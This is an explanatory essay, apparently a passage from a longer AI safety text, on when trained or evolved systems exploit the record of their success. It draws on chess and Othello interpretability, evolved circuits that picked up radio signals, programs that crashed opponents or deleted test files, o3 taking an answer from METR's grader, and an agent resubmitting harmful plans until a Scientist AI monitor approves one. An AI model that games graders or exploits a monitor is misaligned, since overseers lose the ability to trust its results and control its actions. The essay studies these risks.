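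These first probes were nonlinear, which leaves some worry that a complicated enough map can find any algorithm in any network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work too, if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. A linear probe only adds up evidence, so it can't compute this combination. Adding and subtracting simple vectors was enough to control the model's moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies as finding that the model first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves.

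Othello-GPT's only input was a record of the moves, yet it learned to represent the board position. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to have an objective about the position, since a system can't pursue something it doesn't represent. But Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves in random games, not to win, so the experiments can't show that representing the board leads a system to have an objective about it.

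The result also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second version on about 110,000 championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test of such a model by Vafa and colleagues. When two openings led to the same board, the model predicted a move after one opening that it rejected after the other. Most of its games also became invalid when even a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. A model like this couldn't have an objective that depends only on the position, because it treats the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. The version trained on random games doesn't have this fault, probably because random play reaches the same positions by many more routes.

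Cao and colleagues tested whether the better model represented the rules internally. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could distinguish a move onto an occupied square from one that trapped nothing or was out of turn. Another detector used no labelled examples, only how far the model's internal state shifted from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, or 75% after a further transformation of the activations, compared with 50% for guessing. A rules engine catches every illegal Othello move in a log, so a detector like this would be useful mainly for tasks that have no such engine.

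### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open chess engine that works much like AlphaZero, and its training rewards winning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes the engine's moves, without the search that normally runs alongside it. The network's input is 12 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, plus a few facts such as castling rights. It contains no computer file, clock or game result. The network keeps a separate part of its internal state for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the state for one square at a time.

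Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move. They tested this in three ways:

- **Swapping one square's state.** They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied one square's internal state from the altered run into the original. When they copied the square where the third move lands, the network's probability for the right move dropped as much as from 50% to 13%, on average. Most other squares had far smaller effects.
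- **Cutting one connection.** One number in the network often controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's. They set it to zero and left about 1.5 million similar numbers alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less.
- **Reading the future move.** A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a network with random weights.

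This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions, but not that it compares several lines, as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of such comparison. In a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read.

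If the network does search, it may have a mesa-objective. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a reason to doubt that an assessor could read off that objective by finding the look-ahead and working out what it looks for. They decoded the move that the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was different. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the network's own estimate of who would win was better after the winning move than after the move it chose.

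The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the late layers favor safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also checked whether the training target explained the failures. The search that produces the target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move in these puzzles, so the network had probably learned a habit of safe play that is sensible in ordinary games, and the habit overrode its look-ahead.

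An assessor who understood the look-ahead perfectly would therefore predict the wrong move in thousands of positions. The same could happen with a more capable agent, whose planning might be about the game while a habit learned from graders determines its actions, or the reverse.

None of these experiments tested how the network represents a win. They found representations of squares, moves and lines of play, which supports the view that such networks represent only chess. But a probe detects only what someone trains it to detect, so these results can't rule out a representation of the hardware. The input is better evidence that there isn't one, because Leela's network receives the same grids whatever computer it runs on and wherever the result will be stored, and so has no data from which to learn about either.

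### Circuits that used the room they were in

The no-model argument is about planning, but training and evolution keep whatever scores well, whether or not it was planned. If an action happens to raise the score through the hardware, selection can favour it even though nothing in the system represents the hardware.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had a 10 × 10 block of cells and no clock. Each cell responds in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

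A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. A computer loaded 50 circuits onto the real chip in turn, played the tones and scored each circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. For the next generation, it kept the best circuit and made 49 others by recombining and mutating good ones. After about 4,100 generations, the output was perfect.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, so a diagram of the circuit's gates and wires would show them as useless. Holding most of these cells constant caused slight faults, such as stray pulses, but holding one of them constant made the circuit fail badly. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

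This circuit did tell the tones apart, so it didn't cheat. But it relied on effects that the chip's designers had left out of their description, and it had no model of anything, including those effects. When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Moving a system to other hardware is an easy way to test whether it depends on the original.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that came closer to cheating. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own steady wave, at 25 kHz. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output signal, to give evolution a starting point. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily when the researchers examined them. They seem to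 have been picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Each test lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

Here the oscillation is the task variable and the meter's reading is the record. The circuits raised the reading without oscillating, so their result was a forged win. Other circuits in these experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave current a path to ground. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

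### Moves that crashed the opponent

Programs that evolve entirely in software do the same kind of thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board with no edges, and one student evolved a player that moved extremely far from the other pieces. Many opposing programs stored the board as a grid and enlarged it to include each new move. The distant moves made them run out of memory and crash, so the evolved player won by forfeit.

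The player's moves were legal and the record of the game was accurate, but an objective about chess also has to require that the opponent can reply with its full memory, and here it couldn't. The player did not represent memory. It produced a pair of large coordinates, won, and left more descendants than players that chose nearby squares. This also weakens the idea of making a system safe by checking a list of its outputs, because a reviewer would see the harm in "Place a piece at these coordinates" only by running the move through the opponent's code.

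In another account, researchers evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score, even those that were still broken. The deletion therefore gave that candidate no advantage over the others, and selection no longer favored good repairs over bad ones.

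How likely is selection to find a trick like this? Suppose each candidate has a probability *p* of altering the record by accident. The chance that at least one of *n* candidates does so is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

Thompson's experiment tested about 250,000 circuits. If one candidate in a million happens to use the trick, a run of that size has a 22% chance of producing one that does. With ten million candidates, the chance is above 99.99%. Once such a candidate scores well, selection favors it and the trick spreads through later generations.

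Gradient descent can reinforce such an accident too, so lacking a model of the computer is only part of AlphaZero's protection. The engine also rejects illegal moves, which keeps AlphaZero's *p* close to zero.

### Keeping a capable system unaware of itself

A much more capable system might also be able to do without a model of its hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed something like this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His system answers questions using a model of the world that contains no concept of "me". It might have detailed knowledge of computers, including the one it runs on, without representing that computer as the source of its answers. Similarly, a patient could read their own medical chart without realising it was theirs. Such a system would have no reason to choose an answer for its effects, because its model doesn't represent its answers as having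 effects.

One difficulty is that the missing fact may be easy for the system to work out. Russell's AlphaGo++ starts with only a Go board and infers the rest. A system that has read about AI oracles would have much less to infer, if working out which oracle it is improved its predictions.

The other difficulty is that training can select for forecasts that make themselves come true. Suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and the public sees the forecast. A forecast of failure starts a run on the bank and comes true 90% of the time, while a forecast of survival comes true 80% of the time. If developers train the system on how its published forecasts turned out, they reward it more for predicting failure, although nothing in its model connects forecasts to bank runs. They can avoid this by training only on events that its forecasts couldn't have influenced.

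Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rely more on a system's indifference to the effects of its answers than on its ignorance of its hardware. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a *Scientist AI* with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no lasting goals and isn't built to be aware of its own situation. It is supposed to give the probability that the evidence supports, whatever happens as a result. They suggest using it to supervise AI agents by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

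Someone could ask a Scientist AI whether White won a chess game by legal moves. It should treat the file as evidence about the game, and a suspicious edit should lower its confidence. That requires a theory in which the game and the file are separate, and data that help distinguish them. If every file in its data was correct, it faces the same ambiguity as any other learner. But it gains nothing from either answer, so it has no incentive to forge anything, which is an advantage over an agent rewarded for winning.

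An agent supervised by the Scientist AI might have a stake in which plans it approves. Suppose the Scientist AI wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent keeps submitting harmful plans until one is approved. The chance that this happens within 1,000 independent attempts is about 63%. If developers also train the agent on which plans get approved, the approval becomes another record that the agent can learn to exploit.

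Current language models are very different from a self-unaware oracle, because they learn about the real world from text and represent some of what they learn internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, a 2023 model. Newer models can apply what they have learned about computers to the computer they are using, as o3 did when it took the answer from METR's grader.

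Developers could try to remove this knowledge by filtering the training data. But a model that had never read about files, processes and timers would be useless for writing software, one of the main things people want these models for. Keeping a model ignorant of its hardware therefore seems practical for narrow systems and some question-answering, but not for coding agents.

### Three questions to ask

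A designer deciding whether to set the problem aside can ask whether the system's outputs can affect the record in any way except by doing the task, whether training or evolution selected the system based on the record, and whether the system models the record.

If a system's outputs can't affect the record, it hardly matters how the system was trained or whether it models the record. If they can, and the record determined what survived training, the system may exploit the record without modeling it, as the radio circuits did. A system that does model the record can exploit it even if training never rewarded that, because an instruction to win may be enough.

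| System | Can its outputs reach the record by another route? | Was it selected on the record? | Does it model the record? | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No, if the engine has no bugs | Yes, on stored results | No | Check the engine and the stored results, then set the question aside |
| Evolved circuit | Yes, through any physical effect on the meter | Yes | No | Measure the task in a second way and test on other hardware |
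| MuZero playing chess | No, if only legal moves leave the program | Yes | In part, since it predicts reward | Set the question aside, but ask again if anyone adds an action |
| Coding agent with a command line | Yes | Usually, on tests or a grader's verdict | Yes | Define the objective, train on separating cases and test the result |

MuZero is the hardest to classify. Its model predicts a reward that comes from a record, but nothing in training requires the model to represent how the computer stores that record.

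The answers describe the whole set-up, not just the network. A language model that can only submit moves to a separate referee belongs with AlphaZero in the first column, regardless of how much it has learned about computers. Giving the same model a command line moves it to the last row without any change to its weights.
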